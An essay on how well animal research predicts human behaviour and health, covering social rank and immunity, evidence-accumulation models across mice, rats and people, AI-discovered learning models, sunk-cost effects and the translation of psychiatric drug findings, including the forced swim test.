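The human data look similar. Ravi, Shanahan and colleagues (2023) studied a nationally representative sample of 4,543 American adults in *Socioeconomic inequalities in young adulthood disrupt the immune transcriptomic landscape*. They found that socioeconomic status was related to the activity of many immune genes, but body mass index seemed to account for many of these links. We can't tell from the macaque results how much of the human pattern comes from rank itself and how much from diet, work or other differences between rich and poor.

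Researchers have given volunteers cold viruses and found that those who were isolated or under chronic stress were more likely to develop symptoms. Barroso-Batista and colleagues point out that these experiments equalize exposure to the virus but not the volunteers' earlier social lives.

*Cash Transfers and Their Effect on Maternal and Young Children's Health* reports an experiment that changed people's income. Researchers randomly chose American mothers below the poverty line to receive monthly payments totaling about $15,000 over four years, which raised their income by 18%. The payments didn't improve the mothers' mental health, their reports of their children's health, or the body mass index of mothers or children. This is evidence against a large, quick effect of income on those outcomes. But it is a poor test of the macaque finding, because a mother with 18% more money probably has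 much the same rank among the people she knows, and the researchers didn't measure immune function.

I would be more confident in carrying the macaque result over to people if it held in most other species, but it doesn't.

*The costs of dominance* reports that high-ranking goats and pigs have stronger immune defenses than low-ranking ones, but high-ranking Brandt's voles have weaker ones, and one experiment on Norway rats found no relationship. In Xiong and colleagues' groups of four male mice, the second-ranked mouse responded best to a vaccine, with about 60% more of the relevant T cells than the others. Strengthening prefrontal connections was enough to increase the response, so the brain circuit for rank seems to affect immunity in mice. Extending the mouse result to people might lead us to expect the best health in those ranked second, but human health generally improves with each step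 up in status. Macaques are the better guide here, but researchers can tell this partly because they already know the human pattern.

### Dominance and prestige

People defer to each other for at least two reasons. A man may give way to a bully because the bully could hurt him. He may also seek out a good guitarist, listen carefully to her and do her favors, because he admires her playing and hopes to learn from it. In dual strategies theory, a psychological theory of status, the bully has dominance and the guitarist has prestige. Admirers grant prestige voluntarily and can take it back, so the guitarist can't get it by threatening anyone.

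The tube test measures only dominance. A mouse loses by backing out of the tube, and no result could show that one mouse admires another.

Some other animals do things that look more like prestige. When researchers arranged for a low-ranking vervet monkey to be the only one who could open a container of food, the rest of her group groomed her more, though she hadn't threatened anyone. But when a second monkey could also open a container, the first one got less grooming, so the grooming looks more like something given in exchange for food than a sign of admiration. In another experiment, chimpanzees saw two females use different methods to get the same reward, and mostly copied the one who was older and higher-ranking and had introduced useful techniques before. That is closer to human prestige, since people also copy those they look up to. However, the chimpanzees might have been responding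 to her age or dominance rather than her record.

Grooming among the macaques is a weaker example. High-ranking females took part in more of it, but their rank depended largely on when they joined the group, so it can't have been mainly a reward for skill. Animals may well have some elements of prestige, such as copying successful individuals and being friendly to useful ones. But none of these examples shows a reputation for skill that earns deference from strangers, as a famous surgeon's does.

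People also belong to several hierarchies at once. The woman at dinner answers to her boss at work, but he might take orders from her in an amateur orchestra. In Hu's mice, ranks from different tests largely agreed, so a single number described a mouse's rank fairly well. Socioeconomic status is meant to do the same for people by combining income, education and occupation, but it isn't equivalent to an animal's rank, as *Individual history of winning and hierarchy landscape influence stress susceptibility in mice* acknowledges. Hu told Medical Xpress that rank in mice depends more on temperament, while human rank also depends on wealth, family background and education. To predict who will defer to whom, an AI would need to know which hierarchy matters at the moment and what earns status in it, both of which are learned.

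### Deriving social drives from brain circuits

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, tries to explain why people want status. He divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and a part with innate reactions, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate part makes food rewarding and pain unpleasant. But the thought "my boss was impressed with me" is made of learned ideas, and evolution couldn't have built in a detector for it, so Byrnes has to explain how the thought comes to feel good.

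In his account, innate detectors for things like faces and voices signal that another person is there. The brain then learns to produce the same signal when someone only thinks of a person. The signal briefly draws attention away from the thinker's own bodily feelings, so any feeling the brain represents at that moment probably belongs to the other person. The innate part of the brain can respond to that feeling because pleasure and distress are among its basic signals.

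How it responds depends on whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and on how much is at stake. A simple way to write this is

reward = importance × friendliness × the other person's pleasure

Let friendliness run from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend. If a friendly boss is pleased, the reward might be 0.9 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.45. An equally friendly neighbor matters less, so the reward might be 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1. If a rival is pleased, it might be 0.9 × (−0.5) × 1 = −0.45, which is spite. (Byrnes describes the circuit in diagrams, so the formula and numbers are only an illustration.)

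Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want admiration. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact or says hello, and the other person is usually thinking about you at those moments. You therefore learn to want people to be pleased with you in particular, which leads you to seek prestige. He attributes the desire for dominance to a separate circuit that makes other people's fear or submission rewarding.

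Animal research supports parts of Byrnes's account. He models the friend-or-enemy signal on how the hypothalamus handles hunger and fullness, with two groups of neurons that inhibit each other. His proposal about dominance starts from rodents' submissive postures, such as rolling onto their backs. He also cites experiments in which rats freed trapped rats, but only ones they were friendly toward. He concedes that rats might do this for a simpler reason, such as enjoying the sound of a happy squeak, and he found no clear evidence either way on whether rats go out of their way to spite each other. He doesn't know where the friend-or-enemy neurons are, and he calls the specific social circuits the most speculative part of his account. Researchers could test part of it in animals by finding the neurons that detect another animal's face and examining the cells they connect to.

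Other steps depend on knowledge of people. One is Byrnes's suggestion, which did not come from rat experiments, that some sociopaths care very little about approval but still seek dominance. He makes it in a comment on *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, and it fits his view that the two drives are separate.

He also changed his mind about whose admiration people want. He first thought they want it from people they admire, but now thinks it depends on how much is at stake, because someone may care a great deal about the approval of a boss they only mildly like. His nine-year-old worked hard to impress his parents but was indifferent to a four-year-old who idolized him. The rat experiments fit both views equally well, so an AI with only animal data could not have chosen between them.

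## Do animals and people make decisions in the same way?

Simple decisions are easier to compare across species than status, which for people can involve worries a rat can't have, such as what a boss thinks of them. Researchers can give mice, rats and people nearly the same choice, such as one between two flashing lights, and check whether the same equations describe the decisions of all three.

### Adding up evidence

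Suppose there is a light on the left and another on the right. Every tenth of a second one of them flashes, and each flash has an 80% chance of coming from the "good" light. You get a reward for picking the good light, and you can answer whenever you like.

Waiting for one side to get further ahead makes your choice slower but more accurate. If you pick the side of the first flash, you will be right 80% of the time. If you wait until one side is two flashes ahead, you will be right 94% of the time, but you will need 2.9 flashes on average. If you wait for a lead of three, you will be right 98.5% of the time, but you will need 4.8 flashes on average.

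The drift diffusion model is a smoother version of this rule, in which noisy evidence adds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, each of which triggers a different answer. The evidence starts halfway between the boundaries and moves at random, with a tendency toward the correct one. The drift *v* is its average speed in that direction, which is higher when the signal is clearer. The boundary separation *a* is the distance between the boundaries, which is larger for a more cautious decision-maker. The noise *s* is the size of the random movements. The model also includes a non-decision time, for seeing the signal and moving the hand or paw.

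The chance of a correct answer is

accuracy = 1/(1 + exp(−*va*/*s*²))

The average decision time follows from it. The starting point is *a*/2 from each boundary, so a correct decision moves the evidence *a*/2 in the right direction and an error moves it *a*/2 in the wrong one. On average, then, the evidence ends up (*a*/2) × (2 × accuracy − 1) closer to the correct boundary. Since it drifts that way at speed *v*, we can divide by *v* to get the time:

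mean decision time = (*a*/2*v*) × (2 × accuracy − 1)

In the table, *v* and *s* are both 1 and only the boundaries change. The last two columns assume a fixed wait between each decision and the next trial.

| Boundary separation | Accuracy | Mean decision time (seconds) | Rewards per minute with a 1-second wait | Rewards per minute with a 5-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 36 | 8.4 |
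| 2 | 88% | 0.76 | 30 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.36 | 24 | 9.0 |

Deciding hastily is better when the next trial comes quickly, because a mistake wastes little time. A long wait makes it worth being more careful, but only up to a point.

### One game for mice, rats and people

Most comparisons between species are indirect, because each laboratory designs tasks for the animal it studies, and people usually get instructions in words. In *A cross-species framework for investigating perceptual evidence accumulation*, Chakravarty and colleagues avoided both problems by giving 21 rats, 95 mice and 18 people aged 11 to 17 much the same flash-counting task, without telling the people the rule.

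The rodents started each trial by poking their noses into a central hole. Lights then flashed in holes to the left and right, with the 80:20 odds of the example above, until the animal poked its nose into one of them. A correct choice earned a drop of sugar water, and a wrong one led to five seconds in the dark. The people played a video game in which they clicked on an asteroid, watched alien spaceships flash up on either side, and clicked on a side. If they were right, the asteroid blew up and they got points. Mice took four to five weeks to learn the task, rats one to three weeks, and people a few minutes.

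People, rats and mice all seemed to add up evidence. They were more accurate when they took longer, up to about a second, and the drift diffusion model described their choices and response times fairly well. But the model's settings differed between species. People had the highest drift and the widest boundaries, and mice had the lowest drift and the narrowest boundaries, so people were the most accurate, while mice were the fastest and least accurate. Rats had the longest non-decision time.

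So the same form of model applied across species, but with different settings, which can cause large errors in prediction. In the table, an AI that had learned from mice that *a* is 1 would expect people to answer quickly and be right 73% of the time. If people's *a* is really 2, they would be right 88% of the time and take three times as long. Data on rats would show the AI that the settings vary between species, but not whether people's settings are higher or lower.

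Some differences went beyond the model's settings. Rodents' behavior fit a version of the model in which the boundaries move closer together over time, so that the animal accepts weaker evidence the longer it waits. For people, this version fit no better than the one with fixed boundaries. Mice also alternated between stretches of following the flashes and stretches of mostly favoring the left or the right. Rats and people followed the flashes more consistently.

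An AI without human data would have mispredicted people's response times in the flash-counting task if it had assumed that people do whatever earns the most. Chakravarty and colleagues simulated a perfect flash counter to find the response time that would earn rewards fastest, given each species' delays between trials. The assumption would have worked for rats, which came close to that time, but mice answered too soon and people too late.

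The reviewers whose comments appear with the paper were not convinced that species explains all of these differences. A rodent has to move its whole body from one hole to another, while a person only has to click, so their response times don't measure quite the same thing. The researchers used only one level of difficulty, which makes it hard to tell a cautious decision-maker from one who sees the flashes better. If they had analyzed only the stretches when the mice were following the flashes, the mice might have looked more like rats and people. The rats' near-perfect timing is also hard to interpret because they took a long time to start each trial.

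The people weren't a typical sample either. They had all played similar games before, and they had to get more than 90% of ten practice trials right to be included. Their experience and this screening could explain some of their accuracy.

The reviewers also pointed out that a good fit doesn't prove that an animal adds up evidence, since the researchers didn't test the model against other strategies. For example, a mouse that went to wherever it saw one particular flash and ignored the rest would be right 80% of the time. The rise in accuracy with time counts against that strategy, but the basic drift diffusion model doesn't predict such a rise either.

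### Quick mistakes and slow mistakes

In the basic model, correct answers and mistakes take equally long on average if the difficulty and the boundaries stay the same. Cautious people are slower and more accurate than hasty people because their boundaries are wider, but a cautious person's slow answers should be no more accurate than their fast ones.

Rats and people both depart from this prediction, and in one well-studied task they do so in opposite directions. The subject watches dots on a screen, some moving together to the left or right and the rest moving at random, and reports which way the first group is going. People press a key to earn money, and rats lick a spout on one side to earn water. Nguyen and Reinagel (2022), in *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making*, report that in earlier data people's mistakes tend to be slow,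 while rats' mistakes tend to be fast. An earlier study found the same difference even after adjusting the task to make rats and people equally fast and accurate.

Nguyen and Reinagel show that one model can produce both patterns if its settings vary from trial to trial.

If the drift varies from trial to trial, mistakes take longer on average than correct answers. Suppose *a* is 2 and *s* is 1, and the drift is 2 on half the trials, when the person is paying attention, and 0.5 on the other half. The attentive trials take 0.48 seconds on average and are 98% correct. The inattentive trials take 0.92 seconds and are 73% correct. Most of the mistakes come from the inattentive trials, so the average mistake takes 0.90 seconds and the average correct answer takes 0.67.

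If the starting point varies, mistakes are faster than correct answers. Suppose the drift is always 1, but a rat leans toward the left before the dots appear, so the evidence starts three quarters of the way to the left boundary. This helps when the dots move left, but when they move right, the rat starts close to the wrong answer and often reaches it almost at once. The average mistake now takes 0.46 seconds, and the average correct answer takes 0.65 seconds.

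The rat in this example always favors the same side, so its behavior need not involve any randomness. But a constant bias can't fully explain fast mistakes, because rats that don't favor either side make them too. A rat might instead favor the side where it last got water. Previous choices influence later ones in mice, rats, monkeys and people, but the strength of this bias differs between species. In the flash task, mice relied on their previous choice more than rats or people did.

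When Nguyen and Reinagel fitted the model to real data, people tended to have more variable drift and rats more variable starting points, though the two species overlapped a lot. They warn that such fits are unreliable, because many combinations of settings produce the same behavior. They have therefore shown only that a single model could explain both species. They don't know why rats and people differ in this way. They also mention that a bias in drift could explain how both mice and people behave in a task where the choice is whether to respond at all. So it would be too simple to conclude that biases affect the starting point in rodents and the drift in people.

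The difference also depends on the task. In the flash-counting game, people's slower answers were more accurate, as in rats, and Nguyen and Reinagel cite several other human experiments with the same result. An AI trained on rats would have predicted this pattern correctly for people in the game, but it would have wrongly predicted the same pattern for the moving dots. The equations it had learned could describe both patterns, but it would need some human data to choose the right settings for each task.

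### Programs that predict choices

The flash task has a fixed rule, so an animal has little left to learn once it knows the rule. In a bandit task, named after slot machines, the subject repeatedly chooses between two or more options whose payoffs keep changing, and has to notice when a good option turns bad. Psychologists have usually explained these choices with models they wrote by hand, often built around the reward prediction error. Several groups now use AI systems to search for better models.

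In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), Castro, Tomasev and colleagues used a large language model to write short computer programs that predict a subject's next choice. The system scored each program against real choices and built the next round of programs from the better ones. In each of the three species studied, including humans, the programs predicted choices better than the best existing models.

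Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, extended this method and called it DataDIVER. It first finds the programs that predict best, regardless of length or messiness, and then simplifies them while keeping most of their accuracy. They used five datasets, one each from people, monkeys and flies, and two from rats, and tested the programs on subjects whose data had not been used to write them. Overall, the best programs predicted about as well as neural networks, which had previously predicted better than any program a person could read.

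The researchers scored each program by the average probability it gave to the choices the subjects made. They used the geometric average, which penalizes confident mistakes. The best programs outscored the existing handwritten model by 5.8 percentage points on the human data and by 0.5 to 1.4 points on the animal data.

The human program learned in an unexpected way. People chose between four keys, each of which gave between 1 and 100 points. Suppose a key starts with a value of 50, then gives 80 points, then 40. A learner that corrects half of each prediction error raises the key's value to 65 and then lowers it to 52.5, so the value is still higher because of the 80. In the program, the latest reward replaces the old value, so the key is now worth 40. But the 80 also raised the average of recent rewards, and the values of the other three keys drift toward that average. The 80 therefore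 makes the person more likely to leave the key that gave it.

Kasenberg and colleagues checked the data for this pattern, which no one had looked for before, and found it. The most recent reward from a key made people more likely to choose it again, while rewards from two to ten choices earlier made them more likely to switch. The standard model doesn't produce this pattern. The data also matched another odd prediction, that after someone had chosen the same key many times in a row, a single different choice could end the habit. People were more likely to return to a key after a run of five choices than after a run of two, but the chance began to fall for runs longer than five.

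The animal programs looked quite different. The rats' program for a simple choice between two holes had several learning processes that influenced each other. In flies, the speed of learning changed with the fly's recent choices and rewards. The monkeys' program kept the appeal of a new picture separate from the reward the monkey expected from it. Earlier models usually treated novelty as a bonus reward, and they underestimated how eagerly the monkeys tried new pictures.

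The tasks differed as much as the species did, so these results don't establish that people learn by something like short-term memory and animals learn more gradually. People had four keys and up to 100 points, while the rats had two holes and either got water or didn't. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that tasks which look alike may call on different ways of learning. The rat data support this, because the programs for the two rat tasks also differed, though they shared some features. To find out how much of the difference comes from the species, someone would have to give people the rats' task, as Chakravarty and colleagues did with the flashes.

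### How much does the brain keep track of?

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, pursued the same goal differently, by training very small neural networks to predict the choices of individual animals and people. Each unit of such a network holds one number, which the network updates after every choice. This number might represent how much a monkey currently prefers the left option. The number of units needed for the best prediction is therefore a rough measure of how many things the subject tracks.

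Networks with 1 to 4 units were enough to predict the animals' choices, while those that best predicted people's choices had 5 to 20. Ji-An and colleagues think the difference probably reflects both the harder tasks people were given and people's richer thinking.

The animal results provide some evidence for the first reason. When mice only had to follow which of two outcomes currently gave more reward, one or two units were enough for most of them. When they also had to follow which choice led to which outcome, some mice needed up to four. The human tasks were harder still, with up to six possible actions. But people and animals never did the same task, so we can't tell how much of the difference between them is due to richer thinking.

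The networks also captured patterns in behavior that the usual models miss. When a monkey chose an option and got nothing, its value for that option moved toward its value for the other one, instead of toward zero. In people doing a four-option task, a reward sometimes lowered the value of the options they hadn't chosen. That seems to conflict with the human program that DataDIVER found, in which rewards tend to raise those values. The conflict may not be real, because the two methods define value slightly differently, but it suggests that researchers haven't yet settled how people learn even in this simple setting.

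Small networks outperformed simpler models only when trained on at least 500 to 3,000 choices from one subject. Laboratory mice normally make that many, but human volunteers typically made 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained a large network on data from everyone who did a task, then used it to train a small network for each person. In a test with a mouse, this reduced the number of choices needed to about 350.

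### Would a rat's program work for a person?

All three studies applied the same method to several species, but none has shown that a model found in one species can predict behavior in another. Kasenberg and colleagues scored each program on the species and task it came from. Ji-An and colleagues trained and tested their networks within each task and species. Castro and colleagues compared the programs for each species with the best existing models for that species.

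Researchers could test a program of rat learning on people in two ways. The program contains a few numbers, such as a learning speed, that researchers adjust to fit each subject. They could adjust these numbers to fit people and see how well the program predicts people's choices. If it predicted them well, people and rats would probably learn in similar ways. Researchers could also apply the program to people with the rats' numbers.

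An AI that had never seen human data could make predictions only in the second way, which is much harder. In the flash-counting experiment, the drift diffusion model did well after the researchers had fitted it separately to each person, but a model with a mouse's settings would have predicted people badly. Success in the first kind of test would mean that a modest amount of human data could greatly improve the AI's predictions, but not that it could predict anyone without such data.

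### Sunk costs

Someone who has watched an hour of a dull film may stay to the end so as not to waste the hour. But the hour is gone either way, so the decision should depend only on whether the rest of the film is worth watching. Economists call time or money that can't be recovered a sunk cost, and letting it influence a decision is the sunk cost fallacy. Governments do this too, as when the developers of the Concorde airliner kept spending money on it after they knew it was a commercial disaster.

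According to *Sunk costs account for rats’ decisions on an intertemporal foraging task* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2012), the evidence that other species commit the sunk cost fallacy was mixed at best at the time, which had led to the suggestion that the fallacy requires complicated thinking that animals can't do. Wikenheiser and Redish had rats run around a circular track with three feeders, each with its own delay, and concluded that sunk costs affected the rats' choices.

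Other animals have since shown similar behavior. In *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, mice could work for food on a side that required more and more presses. They often returned to that side after it had stopped being worthwhile, and then kept pressing until they got the food. The researchers compare this with an earlier report by Sweis and colleagues. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* extends the finding to two species of monkey.

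*Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* describes two matching tasks, one for rodents and one for people. In Restaurant Row, rodents forage for food and decide whether each offer is worth the wait. In the WebSurf Task, people have half an hour to collect short video clips of four kinds, and a download bar shows how long they must wait for each one. In both tasks, researchers examine whether subjects become more willing to keep waiting the longer they have already waited. Suppose two people each have ten seconds left to wait, but one has just started and the other has already waited ten seconds. If the time already spent doesn't affect their decisions, they should be equally likely to stay.

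This measure has a problem, however, because the people who have already waited are not a random group. Suppose 100 people start waiting for a clip. Fifty love it and never quit. The other fifty are lukewarm, and half of those still waiting quit every ten seconds. Over the first ten seconds, 75 of the 100 people stay, or 75%. Those 75 include 50 keen people and 25 lukewarm ones, so about 62 or 63 of them stay over the next ten seconds, or 83%. The percentage rises because lukewarm people have dropped out. Nobody in the example cares about the time they have spent, yet it looks as if people grow more committed after investing time. The same could happen with rats, which like some foods more than others.

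One result suggests that the sunk cost effect in rats isn't only due to less interested rats dropping out. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions is informed by both the spent and remaining costs* reports that time spent deciding didn't seem to add to the effect. When rats had no separate place to consider an offer, time already spent began to affect their choices only after a few seconds, as if they first made up their minds and only then started to feel invested. If dropouts were the only cause, the effect should begin with the first rat to leave. However, the evidence about timing comes from a small number of rats, and the pattern was clear only after the researchers set aside one rat that took far longer than the others. The sunk cost effect in rodents is therefore likely but not settled.

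If animals share the sunk cost bias, studying them can help explain it in people. A person might continue with a failing project because they committed to it publicly and would be embarrassed to stop. Monkeys presumably don't worry about that, so if they persist too, embarrassment can't be the only cause, though it may still be one of the causes in people. An AI that had learned about sunk costs from monkeys might correctly predict that someone will sit through the rest of a dull film, but it would be less likely to foresee that a minister will keep funding a useless airliner because she promised voters that it would fly.

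## How often do animal findings about mental illness hold up in patients?

Drug development is the largest test of whether animal findings transfer to people. Researchers try treatments in animals, some go on to patients, and regulators approve a few, so we can count how many get through each stage.

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, gathered 122 reviews covering 54 diseases and 367 treatments. Of the 281 treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, 50% reached any human study, 40% reached a randomized trial, and 5% won approval. Yet they also reported 86% agreement between positive results in animals and in people.

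### How 5% and 86% can both be true

The 86% doesn't mean that 86% of the treatments that worked in animals also worked in people. It compares how often studies had positive results. For the 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each, 79% of the animal studies and 62% of the human studies were positive. Dividing 62 by 79 gives 0.78. Ineichen and colleagues calculated a ratio for each treatment and then combined the ratios, which gave 0.86. (They describe the ratio as animal over human, but that would come out above 1.)

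Suppose a drug has positive results in eight of ten animal studies and seven of ten small human trials. Dividing the human success rate by the animal one gives 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88, which looks like excellent agreement. If a large randomized trial then finds no benefit, regulators won't approve the drug, but the ratio hardly changes because this is only one more trial. This seems to happen often, since only 50% of the randomized trials were positive. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that many animal studies and early human trials share weaknesses, such as poor randomization, that make both misleadingly positive.

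The ratio can also be high when animal results don't predict human results at all. If we tossed a coin weighted to land heads 79% of the time for each animal study, and a separate coin weighted to land heads 62% of the time for each human study, the ratio would still be 0.78. To find out whether animal results predict human ones, we would also need to know how treatments that failed in animals do in people, but researchers rarely give those to patients.

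Both figures could be too high because they came from reviews about translation, which researchers may write more often in fields where some treatments have already succeeded. But 166 of the 281 treatments were for diseases of the circulatory system, including stroke, and only 1% of those were approved, compared with roughly one in ten of the rest. For 49 treatments, the first human trial came before the first animal study, so these can't be cases of an animal finding leading to a human one.

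Other counts give different rates because they measure different things. *Animal to human translation* describes a study in which about a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomized trials. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* classifies 83 drugs that went from rodent research on sudden injuries to human trials. Only three were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury in question, but another 29 had approval for a different condition.

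### Mental and neurological illness

Ineichen and colleagues found less agreement between animal and human results for mental illness than for any other group they examined, with a ratio of 0.60, compared with 0.99 for neurological diseases. Of the 16 mental health treatments with more than ten years of history, eight reached a human study, five reached a randomized trial and none won approval.

None of the 16 treatments was approved, but this is weak evidence that the true approval rate is below 5%. If each treatment had a 5% chance of approval, there would still be a 44% chance that all 16 would fail (0.95^16). The ratio of 0.60 comes from only seven treatments, and its 95% range of 0.37 to 0.97 overlaps with the range for neurological diseases, 0.66 to 1.06. Psychiatry probably does worse than neurology, but the size of the difference is unclear. Neurology's 0.99 is also less impressive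 than it looks, because several treatments for Alzheimer's disease and spinal cord injury did well in animals but have had little practical use.

### The forced swim test

Much of the animal research on depression has relied on one test. Researchers put a rat or mouse in a container of water too deep to stand in, with no way out. The animal swims for a while and then floats, moving only enough to keep its nose above the surface. The researchers time how long it floats.

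Roger Porsolt, who worked for drug companies, developed the forced swim test in 1977 after watching rats stop swimming in a water maze. He later recalled that they seemed to have "simply given up hope", according to Han (2026) in *Validity arguments on the legitimacy and ethics of the forced swim test*. He called the animals' floating in the test "behavioural despair". Rats and mice floated less after a dose of almost any antidepressant, which seemed to support this interpretation.

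But floating may be a sensible way to save energy when there is nowhere to go. One group that repeated the test found signs that animals were less stressed in sessions when they floated more. The timing also doesn't match depression, since most antidepressants take several weeks to help a patient but change a rat's behavior within a day. Even so, 72% of papers that reported the test between 2014 and 2018 treated floating as a sign of something like depression, according to a count Han cites.

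The Animals in Science Committee, which advises the UK government, reviewed the test in its *Advice on use of the forced swim test* (2023). It concluded that researchers might be justified in using the test to screen possible antidepressants or to study stress, but that regulators should reject it as a model of depression or for research on anxiety. The test can work as a screen if it separates drugs that help from drugs that don't, even if the rats aren't depressed. To be a model of depression, it would have to share something with the human illness, and the committee noted a lack of evidence connecting anything rodents do in the test with any aspect of human depression.

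Like other rodent tests for depression, the forced swim test may miss new kinds of antidepressant. Robinson (2025) argues in *The development of translational tasks for preclinical psychedelic research in psychiatry* that the test predicts reliably only for drugs that raise levels of monoamines, a group of signaling chemicals that includes serotonin. Some drugs that act on the same receptor as ketamine change how long rodents float but don't help patients.

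Researchers disagree about how accurate the test is as a screen, and some have a stake in the answer. The animal-rights group PETA, which campaigns against the test, says its own analysis found that the test was right less than half the time for new compounds. Emily Trunnell, a neuroscientist at PETA, and a researcher from outside the group also concluded in a journal article that the test is unreliable. *Implementing reverse translational research in psychiatry* (Mundorf and Ocklenburg, 2026) says that the test predicts poorly, but it cites Trunnell's article, so it isn't independent evidence. Han, however, describes a consensus that the test predicts well for a wide range of treatments.

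An animal test can look excellent when researchers try it on known antidepressants, even if most of the new compounds that pass it would not help patients. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 new compounds would help patients, and the test passes 9 of those 10 but also 10% of the others. It would pass 9 good compounds and 99 useless ones, so only about 8% of the compounds that passed would work. That might still be useful to a company, since a compound's chance of working was 1% before the test.

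In November 2025, the UK government announced in *Replacing animals in science* that it would grant no more licenses to use the forced swim test as a model of depression. The three remaining licenses end by 2028. The government promised only to support work on alternatives to the test for drug screening and stress research. PETA's *Good News! Minister Signals End for Forced Swim Test in the UK* reports that a minister intends to stop licensing the test altogether, which goes further than the published policy. PETA also says it has persuaded 13 large drug companies to give up the test, though Trunnell told Han it was hard to know whether companies agreed with the science or just wanted to avoid bad publicity. A parliamentary committee in New Zealand declined to ban the test and favored educating ethics boards instead.

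### A failed class of drugs

CRF1 antagonists block a receptor for the stress hormone CRF (corticotropin-releasing hormone), which scientists isolated in 1981. The case for blocking the hormone looked strong. According to *Is the HPA Axis as Target for Depression Outdated*, putting it into animals' brains produced behavior that resembled depression, and a blocker reduced the effect. Depressed patients also had more of the hormone in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord. *Role of Corticotropin Releasing Factor in the Neuroimmune Mechanisms of Depression* reports that one of the drugs made rats float less in the swim test.

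The first trial in patients seemed to confirm the animal work. *Behavioral Studies and Genetic Alterations in Corticotropin-Releasing Hormone (CRH) Neurocircuitry* reports that the symptoms of twenty people with depression improved when they took a drug called R121919 and returned when they stopped. But the trial had no placebo group and no blinding, so the patients' hopes might have caused the improvement. Development ended after the drug raised liver enzymes, a possible sign of liver damage. A similar drug, CP-316,311, did no better than a placebo, and others failed to treat depression and anxiety. *Depressive disorders* reports that no drug of this kind had successfully completed a definitive late-stage trial.

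The CRF1 antagonist verucerfont affected the human stress system much as the animal work suggested it would. *The HPA Axis as Target for Depression* describes a study of anxious women with alcohol dependence, in which the drug reduced both their hormonal response to social stress and the response of the amygdala to negative images. Researchers may have been wrong to assume that calming this system would relieve depression. The animal evidence was also weaker than it first appeared, because CRF1 antagonists did not consistently work in animal tests for antidepressants.

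### A success that began in animals

Ineichen and colleagues trace glatiramer acetate, an approved drug for multiple sclerosis, at least partly to animal studies. In multiple sclerosis, the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibers, which researchers can examine directly in an animal without having to guess how the animal feels.

Another drug for the same disease, natalizumab, worked well in both animals and people. But it had a severe side effect in people that didn't appear in the animal studies, because the cause was a virus that rodents don't carry.

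Psychiatry's clearest successes are harder to credit to animal research. The first antidepressants came into use around 1960, long before the swim test existed, and Porsolt used drugs of those types to show that the test worked. The Animals in Science Committee nevertheless says that the test enabled the development of established antidepressants.

### Why drugs that work in animals fail in patients

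A difference between species is only one possible explanation. In the case of the CRF1 drugs, *Turning the ′Tides on Neuropsychiatric Diseases* points out that the hormone also acts on a second receptor, CRF2, which is less prominent in rodents than in primates. If that difference matters, recording from more mice won't solve the problem.

Researchers may also be measuring the wrong thing. Stressed rodents often lose their preference for weak sugar water over plain water, and researchers treat this as a loss of pleasure, a common symptom of depression. But depressed people showed no such deficit on a similar test, even though they reported less pleasure in life. Robinson suggests that depression mainly affects how people learn from past rewards and look forward to new ones. If so, a drug that restores a rat's preference for sugar water may correct a deficit that patients don't have.

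Badly designed experiments can make a useless treatment look good in any species. Researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, though most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals got drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. Robinson adds that doses in traditional rodent tests for depression are often 10 or even 100 times higher than the equivalent of what patients take.

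Some results don't even hold from one laboratory to the next. *Mouse study sheds light on reproducibility of psilocybin research*, from the European Animal Research Association, describes five California laboratories that ran the same tests on mice after a dose of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. In the pooled results, the mice were more anxious ten minutes after the dose. A day later, the drug had no consistent effect on anxiety, social behavior or behavior resembling depression.

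*The 5% Problem* (Sueur, 2026) argues that better experiments won't close the gap between animal and human results, because more rigorous animal studies tend to find smaller effects. Sueur favors replacing animals with other methods. But if bias exaggerated the earlier results, the smaller effects may be more accurate and might predict human results better.

The human diagnosis can be too vague. According to Tanaka (2025), in *From Monoamines to Systems Psychiatry*, depression is not a single illness, and researchers know this but rarely design trials around it. Suppose a drug improves scores on a depression scale by 5 points, but only in the 20% of patients whose stress hormones are overactive. If a trial enrolls everyone with depression, the average benefit is 1 point. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

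patients per group = 16 × (*s*/*d*)²

where *d* is the average benefit and *s* is the typical spread of scores, and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If *s* is 8, a trial of the right patients needs about 41 people per group, while a trial of everyone needs 1,024. A trial with 100 people per group would probably find nothing, and the drug would look like a failure of animal research. Differences between patients may be one reason the CRF1 drugs failed, though nobody has shown how much each of these problems contributed.

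### Giving people the animals' tests

In most of this research, animals and patients do completely different things. A rat swims, while a patient answers questions about mood and sleep. Mundorf and Ocklenburg recommend reverse translation, which means taking a task built for animals and adapting it for people. (Other researchers use the term differently.)

Rodents in an open arena usually stay close to the walls. In a human version, people also kept to the edges, especially those with agoraphobia or high sensitivity to anxiety. Another rodent test uses a raised, plus-shaped platform with walls along two of its arms. Rodents tend to avoid the open arms, and people did the same in a mixed-reality version. How much people avoided the open arms depended on their anxiety and on drugs.

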